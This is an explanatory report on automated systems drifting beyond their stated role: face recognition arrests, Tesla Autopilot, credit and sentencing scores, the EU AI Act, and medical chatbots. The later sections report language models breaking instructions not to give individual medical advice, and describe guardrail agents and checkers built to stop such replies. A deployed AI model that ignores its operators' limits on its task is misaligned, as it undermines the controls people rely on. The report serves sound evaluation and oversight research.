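Police use face recognition to compare a picture of an unknown person with a database of photographs. The program returns the most similar faces, and may do so even if that person isn't in the database. Many American police forces therefore define a match as an investigative lead, which officers must support with other evidence before they arrest anyone.

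In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a 2018 theft of watches from a shop. Michigan State Police had searched a database using a poor-quality image from the shop's security video, and the results included Williams's old driving licence photo. The report carried a notice that the match was only a lead and not probable cause for arrest. A detective then put Williams's photo in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not seen the theft in person. She picked Williams, and the police used her choice to get a warrant. They held him for about 30 hours.

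The line-up was a weaker check than it looked, because a program chooses people who resemble the culprit, and a witness may choose the same person for the same reason. Suppose half of a program's leads are wrong, and witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time. If they pick an innocent suspect 10% of the time, an identification raises the probability of guilt from 50% to 86%. If innocent suspects resemble the culprit so closely that witnesses pick them 40% of the time, the probability rises only to 60%. Police who give an identification the same weight in both cases will arrest many more innocent people.

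The same sequence occurred in Detroit in February 2023, when police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after a face recognition match and a photo line-up in which the victim picked her picture. She was eight months pregnant, but the victim had not described the carjacker as pregnant. In New York in 2025, police held Trevis Williams for more than two days after a match, although he was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described. That year, Angela Lipps, of Tennessee, spent more than five months in jail after police in Fargo, North Dakota, used a match to link her to bank fraud. Her bank records helped show that she had been in Tennessee at the time.

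In January 2025 the Washington Post published an investigation of 23 police departments that had detailed records of their face recognition use. Fifteen departments had arrested people after matches without independent evidence linking them to the crime, in most cases against the departments' own policies. The newspaper knew of at least eight wrongful arrests in the country. The true number is probably higher, since police often don't tell defendants that they used the technology. Calculating how often a search leads to a wrongful arrest would require knowing how many searches police make and what happens after each one.

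Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in June 2024. Under the settlement, police may not arrest someone on a face recognition match alone, or on a match followed directly by a photo line-up. They need independent evidence before holding a line-up. This addresses the specific failure in his case, which a general instruction to treat matches as leads did not. The city also agreed to train officers and to audit past cases in which police used face recognition to obtain arrest warrants. A Maryland law, in force since October 2024, bars police from using a match as the only basis for probable cause, but it gives less protection if officers can count a tainted line-up as additional evidence.

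### Driver assistance treated as a driver

Tesla's Autopilot controls a car's speed and keeps it in its lane, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. According to Tesla's manuals, the steering function is intended for controlled-access highways, which have no crossings or traffic lights. For years, however, drivers could turn it on elsewhere, and some paid little attention once it was on.

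The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024. It had reviewed 956 reported crashes and analysed 467 of them in detail. In 211 of these, the front of the car hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or to hit less hard. Investigators could judge how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the frontal crashes, and in 59 of those it was at least five seconds. The agency found that foreseeable misuse had apparently played a part in at least 13 fatal crashes. It concluded that Autopilot's checks on drivers' attention were too weak for a system that allowed drivers to do so little.

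These findings are much stronger evidence of harm than the FDA had for stroke software, because investigators could connect specific crashes to inattentive drivers. They don't show that Autopilot causes more crashes than ordinary driving. That would require comparing crash rates per mile on similar roads, and NHTSA lacked complete data even on the crashes. Tesla mostly learned of crashes in which the car had a working data connection and an airbag or similar device deployed, but airbags deploy in only about 18% of the crashes that police record.

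In December 2023, while the investigation was still open, Tesla recalled more than two million cars and sent them a software update with more prominent alerts and additional checks on drivers. By April 2024 NHTSA had opened a second investigation into whether the update was adequate, because crashes had continued. The agency also noted that drivers had to turn on part of the remedy themselves and could easily turn it off.

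Courts have differed on how much responsibility Tesla shares with drivers for crashes. Juries in California found for the company in two Autopilot cases in 2023. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned Tesla a third of the responsibility for a crash that killed Naibel Benavides Leon, and ordered it to pay about $243 million, mostly in punitive damages. The driver had Autopilot on when he reached for a dropped phone and ran through a junction. He had also been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. The trial judge let the verdict stand in February 2026. In a separate case about advertising, California's Department of Motor Vehicles decided in December 2025 that the name "Autopilot" had misled consumers, and Tesla then stopped using it to market cars in the state.

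### How a definition loses its hold

A system's users can change while the software and the cases stay the same. A triage alert that helps a radiologist with 40 urgent exams choose which to open first can mislead a surgeon who reads the scan on a phone. In the Williams case, a face recognition result passed from a trained analyst to a detective, and then to a witness who had seen only the video. Each recipient was less able than the person before to judge how good the match was. Testing a system with its first users is therefore weak evidence that it is safe for later ones.

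Sometimes the mix of cases changes instead. Stroke software that works well for M1 blockages becomes less reliable as doctors start looking for blockages in smaller vessels. Its accuracy on each type of blockage stays the same, but its average accuracy falls because more of the cases involve smaller vessels. The same problem arose with Autopilot when drivers went from using it on motorways to using it on roads with cross traffic. People may not notice this kind of change because the screen and controls look the same.

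AI scribes come to be used beyond their defined task mainly because their makers add features. The maker can test a new feature before releasing it, and a regulator can see it in the product. But a small update can reach hundreds of hospitals at once. Doctors may trust a scribe's new diagnoses because they have found its notes reliable, even though the maker has never tested the diagnoses.

In face recognition and driver assistance, people skipped checks that the system's defined task required. Detectives were supposed to find independent evidence, and drivers were supposed to watch the road. Both checks take effort every time and usually don't change the outcome, so they are easy to skip. Automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too much, makes skipping them even easier.

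The default path can also deteriorate until it no longer works in time, even though it still exists on paper. Suppose 150 of 1,000 stroke patients have a blockage and the software flags 65% of them, leaving about 53 unflagged. If radiologists read every unflagged scan promptly and catch 95% of the blockages, they miss about three. But if the hospital comes to rely on the alerts and a fifth of unflagged scans no longer get a prompt reading, about 13 patients with blockages go without a timely diagnosis, although neither the software nor the radiologists have become less accurate. A hospital that monitors only the software's sensitivity would not detect the change.

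### Which remedies work?

Warnings have the weakest record. Detroit's detective had a report that stated the limits of the match, and Tesla's drivers had manuals and on-screen alerts. Warnings may have prevented misuse that nobody recorded, but they clearly weren't enough on their own. The MHRA, like the device risk standard discussed earlier, ranks them below changes to the design. A product's name may also undermine its warnings. In a 2019 survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research group, 48% of people thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using a system called "Autopilot". At most 33% thought so for any of the four rival system names.

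Training is more likely to help when people misuse a system because they don't understand it, as the FDA feared with stroke software. NHS England and the Detroit settlement both require training. But neither the FDA nor NHS England has published figures showing that it reduced misuse, and in the trial described earlier, doctors with 20 hours of AI training still followed wrong suggestions. Training is even less likely to help a driver who knows the rules but is bored. It also has to be repeated whenever staff change or the software gains a function.

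Technical limits can prevent some misuse completely. After a fatal Autopilot crash in Florida in 2016, the US National Transportation Safety Board recommended that carmakers stop such systems from running outside the conditions they were designed for. In 2019 another Florida driver died in a similar crash, when his Tesla drove under a lorry that was crossing the highway. Restricting Autopilot to roads without cross traffic would have kept it off in both places. The drivers would have had to steer for themselves, though they might still have been inattentive and crashed.

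A limit on where a system runs does not control how people use it there. General Motors restricts its Super Cruise system to roads it has mapped and uses a camera to check that the driver is watching. In 2022, 53% of regular Super Cruise users told the IIHS that they were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving, compared with 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of users of Nissan's less capable system. The survey measured opinions, not crash rates, and the camera may stop drivers from acting on those opinions. But the results suggest that a system that works well within its limits can encourage drivers to expect too much of it.

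For scribes, the equivalent limit is to remove the diagnostic function, which the TGA accepts as one way to comply. This works better than a disclaimer if the function is separate from the rest of the product. If the same language model writes the notes and can also produce a diagnosis unprompted, the maker needs to test how often diagnoses still appear after it removes the button for requesting them. Limits can also delay care. Sending a stroke product's alerts only to radiologists would prevent surgeons from misreading a missing alert, but it could also delay surgeons who need to prepare for an operation.

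Audits of actual use have been the best way to discover scope creep. The TGA examined what scribes did and found device functions in eight that their makers had described as administrative. The Washington Post compared police records with police policies and found arrests made without independent evidence. Auditors need access to such records, and may not get it if cooperation is voluntary. Of the roughly 100 suppliers the TGA surveyed, 60 didn't answer. NHS England tells hospitals to secure contractual rights to audit suppliers and manage changes in function, including when the supplier updates its AI model. This is sensible because a hospital that discovers a new function after signing the contract may have little power to refuse it.

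An audit can find misuse only after it has begun, and prevents more of it only if someone acts on the findings. It should cover both the system's output and what people do next. An audit of face recognition should check what evidence police had before each line-up and arrest, and an audit of stroke software should measure how long unflagged scans waited and check who read them.

Monitoring overrides and abstentions could give an earlier warning. Suppose a system is wrong in 5% of cases, and its users change its answer in 4%. If a year later the system has not improved and they change only 0.5%, they are correcting at most a tenth of its errors. But a falling override rate can also mean that the system has improved. To tell whether the system is better or its users are less careful, the operator needs to check a sample of cases independently or add a few cases with known answers.

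Cases where the system gives no result are just as informative. They made up 11% of scans at hospital A in Kunst and colleagues' study. A hospital could track what happened to those patients, and whether radiologists read their scans as quickly as before it installed the software. If their waits grow, the routine reading process is getting weaker, and the hospital can add radiologist time or turn off the alerts before staff start treating a missing flag as an all-clear. There is still little direct evidence that this kind of monitoring reduces harm. Its main advantage over counting crashes or injuries is that it measures the loss of a safeguard while there is still time to restore it.

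## When does the law look past a system's stated role?

An output can count as a decision even if it is called a score, a lead or advice. In EU data protection law, producing a score is a decision if the organisation that receives the score relies on it heavily. By contrast, an American court allowed judges to use risk scores in sentencing if they read a set of warnings and had other reasons for the sentence. The EU's AI Act starts from the purpose a company states before it sells a system, but limits what the company can gain by stating that purpose narrowly.

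### A credit score that counted as a decision

SCHUFA, a German company, calculates how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and told it to erase some that she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its methods, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its partners made the decisions.

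Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. If the credit agency SCHUFA's score was only preparation for the lender's decision, Article 22 didn't apply to SCHUFA.

The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that reading in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that the word "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score. SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically, which met the second condition. The third condition, a significant effect, depended on how banks used the scores. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer a loan "in almost all cases". Producing a score is therefore an automated decision in its own right if the recipient "draws strongly"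 on it.

The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally could not, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Two companies could then avoid a duty that a single company doing both jobs would have had.

Credit scoring can still be lawful after the judgment, because Article 22 allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Michalsons explains that the case went back to the court in Wiesbaden, which had to decide whether German law provides such an authorisation. That court had already expressed serious doubts, because the German provision regulates the use of scores but not their creation.

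Two weeks later, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the same test to an algorithm that sorted jobseekers by their chances of finding work. Counsellors at the public employment service had the final say on what support people got, but the court held that the calculation could still be an automated decision if it largely determined the outcome. In February 2025 the Court of Justice dealt with the secrecy problem in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of Dun & Bradstreet's automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had actually used her data. If a company claims that such an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy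 against the customer's interest in an explanation.

The main limit on the SCHUFA ruling is that it depends on how the recipient uses the score. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding that banks drew strongly on it. A bank that treats the same score as one factor among many might not meet that test.

As with the Home Office's red, amber and green visa ratings, a high refusal rate among low-scoring applicants doesn't by itself prove that the score influenced the decisions. Suppose a bank refuses 95 of 100 applicants with low scores. The score added five refusals if the bank's loan officers would have refused 90 of them without seeing it, but 75 if they would have refused only 20.

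### A risk score at sentencing

A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after citing a report that rated him a high risk. The report came from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending by comparing a person with similar people. Prosecutors said he drove the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. According to ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*, Loomis argued that using COMPAS violated his right to due process, either because its method was secret and he couldn't challenge it, or because it took his gender into account.

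COMPAS was also used outside its original role. Its maker, Northpointe, had developed it to help corrections departments decide on treatment, supervision and parole. An expert witness testified that COMPAS was not designed for decisions about imprisonment and that judges who used it ran a "tremendous risk" of overestimating how dangerous someone was. A mistake does more harm in sentencing. A score that is too high may lead a corrections officer to schedule needless meetings with someone on probation, but it may lead a judge to add years to a sentence.

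In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence and allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores when diverting low-risk offenders from prison, assessing whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community, and setting the terms of that supervision. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. A score must not be the determinative factor, and the judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. The permitted and prohibited uses are hard to separate, because a judge who concludes that an offender can't be supervised safely in the community has nearly decided on prison.

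The two courts relied on different evidence of influence. The European judges used a finding about how banks generally respond to low scores. In Wisconsin, the sentencing judge said that COMPAS had only corroborated other findings and that the sentence would have been the same without it. *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, an account of the ruling by COMPAS's maker, equivant, emphasises that those other findings supported the score. But a judge who has seen a score can't reliably know what sentence they would have chosen without it. A score can also do a lot of harm without determining any single case. If high scores added six months to each of 1,000 sentences, they would add 500 years in prison, even though every judge could honestly give other reasons for the sentence.

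### Can warnings do what the court asked?

The Wisconsin justices required any report to a sentencing judge that contains a COMPAS score to include warnings, which in summary are:

- The company keeps secret how COMPAS weighs factors and calculates risk.
- The scores rest on data about groups, so they can't identify a particular person who will reoffend.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a study to check it on Wisconsin's population.
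- Some studies have raised questions about whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- Northpointe developed it for use by corrections departments after sentencing.

To correct a score, a judge needs to know whether it is too high or too low, and by how much. Suppose 60% of people with a certain score reoffend in the national sample. A judge who reads the warning about Wisconsin learns that the local figure may differ, but not whether it is 45% or 70%. The warning about minority offenders suggests a direction but no amount, and the one about secrecy gives neither. The warning about group data applies to every statistical prediction, so it gives no reason to doubt one score more than another. At best, the warnings make judges more cautious about all scores, including the accurate ones.

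*State v. Loomis*, a 2017 comment in the Harvard Law Review, is also sceptical, arguing that the warnings don't convey how strong the criticisms are, and that judges lack the information to evaluate such tools and are under pressure to use them. In the trial described earlier, doctors followed an AI's wrong suggestions even after training.

Researchers could test the warnings by giving judges the same written cases with different scores, some with the warnings and some without. If a high score added 12 months to the average sentence without the warnings and 11 months with them, the warnings would have very little effect. Researchers could also study the actual sentences judges have given. COMPAS rates risk from 1 to 10 and labels scores of 8 or more "high". If sentences rose much more between scores of 7 and 8 than between 6 and 7, the label would probably be influencing judges.

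A local validation study would help judges more than a warning that nobody has done one, because it would give them the reoffending rate for each score in Wisconsin. Courts could also have judges record a provisional sentence before seeing the score, which would show how often the score changes their minds.

### Purpose and misuse in the AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on the providers of "high-risk" systems. A provider is roughly anyone who develops a system and offers it under their own name. High-risk systems are either certain regulated products or systems intended for listed uses in eight areas, such as employment, policing and migration. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives CV sorting and credit scoring as examples.

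Article 3 defines intended purpose by what the provider says in its instructions, advertising, other statements and technical documentation. It defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside that purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Misuse by a customer doesn't make the original product high-risk, but the provider of a high-risk system must consider foreseeable misuse when it manages risks.

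According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider can't avoid the high-risk category by excluding a use in its terms of service if its examples or marketing promote that use. If a company's adverts show its "CV organiser" ranking candidates, the company is selling a recruitment tool.

Adding a human reviewer doesn't change a system's risk category either. The European Commission reasons that human involvement doesn't alter a system's purpose, and that the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Software that identifies people by comparing their faces with a police database therefore doesn't become low-risk just because a detective has to confirm each lead.

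### The exemption for minor tasks

Article 6(3) exempts systems that fall under a listed use but don't materially influence the outcome of decisions. The provider must show that the system does at least one of four kinds of task. The table uses examples from the draft guidelines.

| Kind of task | Could be exempt | Would not be exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents in a visa file "useful" or "less useful" |
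| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed decision | Proposing a substantially different solution |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Finding past benefit checks that depart from usual practice | Proposing outcomes for live cases |
| Preparing for an assessment | Showing an official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending an outcome for the case |

The Commission says software that scores or ranks material for a decision is likely to do more than a narrow procedural task. The exemption is therefore stricter than the usual view of triage, which treats reordering a queue as the mildest role. The Home Office's visa-rating tool, for instance, would probably not have qualified if the Act had applied to it, even though officials made every decision.

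A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics, such as their health, reliability or finances. Credit scoring is profiling, so a provider can't claim the exemption by arguing that banks barely use its scores. Even systems that look harmless can lose the exemption under this rule. In one of the Commission's examples, software that checks hiring decisions for inconsistencies could qualify as detecting patterns, but not if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

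A provider also cannot avoid the rules by dividing a system into parts. For example, one program might extract facts from CVs and another score the candidates. The first might be exempt on its own, but the Commission would treat the two as one high-risk system if their joint output materially influences who gets hired. The Court of Justice had a similar concern about dividing a credit decision between a scoring company and a bank.

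Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify, and they must record their reasons before selling the system. Authorities can review the classification and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. But an authority that doesn't know how customers use the system may have little reason to question the provider's recorded reasons if they seem plausible.

### When a customer takes on the provider's duties

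Under Article 25, a customer or other third party legally becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. For example, an employer that buys software for filing CVs and sets it up to rank candidates would take on the provider's duties, including risk management, technical documentation and a conformity assessment.

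This puts responsibility on whoever made the change, but an employer may lack the training data or test results it needs to meet these duties. The original provider must cooperate and supply information unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The employer may then be unable to comply, and its only lawful choice is to stop using the software in this way.

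Article 25 is harder to apply when use changes gradually. An employer's managers might start treating a filing category as a sign of quality without anyone altering the software or announcing a new purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could clarify when such a habit amounts to a change of purpose.

### What applies in December 2026

The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act, partly because the technical standards that providers need were late. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025),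 a timeline updated in October 2026.

The Commission published draft guidelines on classification on 19 May 2026. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that consultation closed on 23 July and that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year. Even the final version won't be binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

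Until December 2027, someone refused a loan because of a score must therefore rely mainly on the GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment. The GDPR may change too. Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported on 1 July that a separate proposal to amend it still had to go through the legislative process.

### Actual influence or stated purpose?

Judging a system by its actual influence reflects the harm it causes more closely than judging it by its stated role. An applicant who loses a loan because of a score is no better off if the scoring company's contract with the bank calls the score "information". Judging by influence also takes into account customers who start relying on a system more than its maker intended.

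But a provider can't measure that influence before it has customers, and it may need to know before launch which tests to run. Suppose a company sells the same score to three banks, which refuse 97%, 60% and 35% of low-scoring applicants. The first bank clearly draws strongly on the score, and the third probably doesn't. The second is hard to classify, and any of them could change its policy next month.

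Banks could also make their reliance on the score look weaker than it is. If the first bank approved ten of every 100 low-scoring applicants at random, its refusal rate would fall to about 87% without anyone considering an application more carefully. Courts would need to examine whether staff had the time, information and authority to disagree with the score, and whether they ever did so for a reason.

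Rules based on purpose lead to the same result for all three banks, and the profiling exception is particularly easy to apply in advance. The exception's drawback is that some systems with little influence will face the full set of duties. That seems acceptable for credit scores and other judgements about people, because a provider that misjudges its system's influence may not find out until many people have lost loans or jobs.

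A system's purpose is therefore the better test for deciding what its provider must prove before sale, while its influence on decisions better shows whether that proof still covers how customers use it. The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale. For a credit score, that monitoring should include each bank's refusal rate at each score and a sample of applications that loan officers judge before seeing the score.

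## Can a general-purpose model be held to a narrow task?

Developers can hold a general-purpose model to a narrow task fairly well, but only with software and people around it to enforce the limits. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can write about almost anything, and its users choose what to ask. Telling it to stick to one task is a weak limit on its own.

A system can do no more direct harm than its worst permitted output. Free text removes most of the protection that a short list of outputs gives, because a chatbot's outputs include every message it could write. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows up to $10^{800}$ different 200-word replies, including some that tell the reader to take a fatal dose of a drug.

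The statistical guarantees weaken too, because they require future cases to resemble the test cases. A screening classifier receives mammograms, while a medical chatbot may receive questions about a rash, a child's fever, or suicide. Its developer can't draw a representative sample of questions before launch, and people may ask different things once they learn what the chatbot can do.

### Instructions and training

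Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024), in *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, tested whether instructions could keep GPT-4 and Llama 3 within the FDA's limits for unregulated decision support. They told both models to support a health professional's judgement without directing it, and in particular not to give a specific diagnosis or treatment in an emergency. They asked about preventive care and about an emergency in each of five medical fields, repeating each request five times. In the emergencies, GPT-4 broke these instructions in all 25 responses and Llama 3 in 13 of 25.

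The researchers judged all the advice clinically appropriate. That seems generous to Llama 3, which in their examples recommended aspirin for a stroke and for an opioid overdose. Aspirin can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding, and it does nothing for an overdose. But for the overdose, GPT-4 advised calling emergency services, starting CPR and giving naloxone, which reverses the effects of opioids. A model that followed its instructions would have been less useful to that patient.

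Both models followed the rule in their final answers about preventive care, but in four cases Llama 3 displayed forbidden advice and then replaced it with a refusal. A user could have read that advice, so a filter needs to act before the text reaches the screen.

GPT-4 and Llama 3 are now old, and newer models follow instructions better. But *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) treats instructions as an insufficient safeguard. Worried patients ask what is wrong with them, and a model trained to be helpful may tell them, even if instructed not to.

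Developers can also train a model to decline certain requests. This can make forbidden replies much rarer, but the model can still produce them, so developers have to measure how often it does. The measurement applies only to the kinds of request they tested.

### Checkers and fixed formats

A separate checker is stronger because it can stop a reply that the first model has already written. Small failure rates still add up over a conversation. Suppose a model gives forbidden advice in 8% of its replies, and a checker catches nine out of ten of these. Advice then reaches the user in 0.8% of replies. If slips are independent, the chance of at least one in a conversation with 13 replies is

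$$1-0.992^{13} \approx 10\%$$

The checker also needs a clear rule to apply. When Vedadi and colleagues had three people label 1,309 turns from earlier AI consultations, the raters agreed only 80% of the time on whether a turn contained individual medical advice. A checker trained on such labels will reproduce some of their inconsistency.

Fixed formats give a firmer limit. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and in constrained decoding, software rules out any token that would break the required format. If the format allows only four answers, the bound on harm applies again, whatever the user asks. But if the format only requires certain headings, the model can still write anything under them.

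Finally, a developer can divide the work so that the part of the system that talks to the user has less authority than the whole system. Google researchers have tested this approach in medicine.

### Taking a history without giving advice

Vedadi and colleagues built g-AMIE, a version of Google's medical chatbot AMIE with added guardrails. It questions patients but must not give them a diagnosis or a recommendation that fits their own case. It has three parts, all based on the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash:

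- A dialogue agent takes the patient's history, asks questions to test possible diagnoses, and then summarises what it has learned so that the patient can correct it.
- A guardrail agent checks every reply before the patient sees it, and rewrites any that contain individual advice, up to three times.
- A note-writing agent drafts a medical note and a message to the patient with a diagnosis and next steps. Constrained decoding fixes the structure of the note.

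A doctor then reads the conversation, edits the drafts, and either sends the message or arranges a follow-up consultation. The patient gets no diagnosis until the doctor approves it.

The team tested g-AMIE on 60 invented cases. Actors played the patients by text, and their scripts had them raise concerns and ask questions, including about their diagnosis. The actors went through the same cases with two groups of clinicians who had to follow the same no-advice rule. One group was 20 early-career primary care doctors, and the other was 10 nurse practitioners and 10 physician assistants. Experienced doctors reviewed the results without knowing who had done each interview.

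| Result | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Primary care doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Consultations that definitely contained advice | 0% | 5% | 15% |
| Top diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Messages the reviewing doctor accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |

g-AMIE kept to its task about as well as the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and better than the doctors. Its lapses were mild. In one, it told a patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful. But with only 60 cases, the true share of consultations without advice could be anywhere from about 80% to 96%, and definite advice could occur in up to 5%. A single rater assessed each conversation.

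The comparison with clinicians is only partly informative. Doctors learn to link their questions to a diagnosis and to tell patients what they think, but these doctors had no training in withholding their opinions or consulting by text. Vedadi and colleagues warn against using the results to judge how clinicians perform in practice.

The doctors' review protected patients less than one might expect from the design. Editing improved the quality of g-AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 cases and lowered it in 13. Some of this decline may be chance, since very good first drafts have more room to get worse. Independent doctors also judged that the reviewers had failed to edit the patient message appropriately in 43% of cases. The review did ensure that a doctor took responsibility for the advice, and it took about 40% less time than a full consultation by text had taken in an earlier study.

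The division of work could also be stricter. The dialogue agent keeps a list of possible diagnoses to help it ask better questions, so it could reveal one if both its instructions and the guardrail failed. An agent that could only choose from approved questions would be safer in this respect, but would probably take a poorer history.

A ban on individual advice can be dangerous in an emergency. The researchers define such advice to include referrals and other interventions suited to the patient. Taken literally, the ban would stop g-AMIE from telling someone with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance, and the reviewing doctor might not read the case for hours. A real service would need an exception for emergencies or a doctor available immediately.

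### AMIE with real patients

Google then tested AMIE in a wider role at a clinic in Boston. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 adults chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. This time AMIE told patients about possible diagnoses, with disclaimers, and suggested topics to discuss with their doctor. A doctor watched every chat live and could stop it if, for example, the patient became very distressed or the conversation might cause harm.

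The supervising doctors never had to stop a chat, though by the rule of three, the true rate of such events could still be as high as 3%. They spoke to patients three times: to rule out an emergency, to explain when to seek emergency care, and to correct a date. Without a supervisor, the first two gaps could have mattered.

The study also shows how hard it is to control what a conversation is about. The researchers excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints and anyone who needed emergency care. Yet two of the 114 people who started a chat met an exclusion criterion, one related to pregnancy and the other to mental health. The reason recorded for their appointment did not match what they wanted to discuss. An imaging clinic can reject a scan with the wrong views before the software receives it, but a conversation may be well under way before it becomes clear that the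 case is outside the chatbot's task. The chatbot then needs to recognise this and hand the patient over.

AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who went on to see a clinician, and its top choice was correct for 55. Raters who did not know who had written each treatment plan found no significant difference in safety between AMIE's plans and the clinicians', but considered the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians could examine their patients and see their records. They could also see AMIE's chat, so their diagnoses were not independent of AMIE's.

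In 16 of 60 survey responses, the clinician reported having had no chance to read the conversation or its summary before the appointment, so the later human check was incomplete. The live supervisors made up for this in the study, but a cheaper service without them would depend on the clinician to correct any wrong impression AMIE had given. Halfway through the study, the researchers switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash because responses were slow. They expected little loss of quality, but 50 patients per model are too few to confirm that the two are equally safe.

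### ChatGPT Health's triage advice

Most people who ask a chatbot about their symptoms do so without a doctor's supervision. OpenAI publicly launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, and among other things it recommends how urgently someone should see a clinician. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested these recommendations that month in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. Doctors wrote 30 cases in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as test results. The team varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to care, and whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms, which produced 960 prompts. Each prompt asked for one of four answers: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24–48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

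ChatGPT Health gave an answer in the required format every time, but its answers were often wrong. It recommended waiting 24–48 hours in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%). It also recommended too much care in 65% of responses about patients who could safely stay at home, though it sent none of them to the emergency department.

The 52% figure comes from only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. ChatGPT Health never recommended too little care in a further 128 responses about stroke, meningitis, a severe allergic reaction and a tear in the main artery. The test therefore shows that it can be excellent on classic emergencies and poor on conditions that are dangerous because of how they may develop, but not that it misses half of all emergencies.

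According to Pulse, a British publication for GPs, OpenAI welcomed independent research but replied that the study didn't reflect how people typically use the product, and that it continually updates the product. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined the first objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They gave the cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with the original prompt. They also rewrote the cases in a patient's words and asked for either a free answer or a single letter. Two AI judges converted the free answers to the four-level scale. The table shows how many of 12 responses recommended the emergency department, with a range where the judges disagreed.

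| Emergency | Original prompt | Patient's words, free answer | Patient's words, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 | 3–6 | 12 |
| Asthma, with test results | 12 | 7–8 | 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Share with too little urgency | 17% | 50% | 21% |

The free answers were less dangerous than the 50% figure implies. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones (acids that build up without insulin), see a doctor that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The judges scored this as "within 24–48 hours" because they had to rate the main recommendation and ignore conditional advice. A doctor who reviewed a sample considered such advice safe, and also disagreed with the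 original study's conclusion that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department immediately.

Forcing a model to pick one option can also make its advice worse. In an earlier experiment on a different asthma case, the same team found that GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers but in only 4 of 25 when it had to choose a letter. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 25 to none. Two Claude models gave the right answer every time in both formats. Results from ordinary conversation may not carry over to a product with four fixed outputs, so a developer who builds one from a chatbot has to test it with those outputs.

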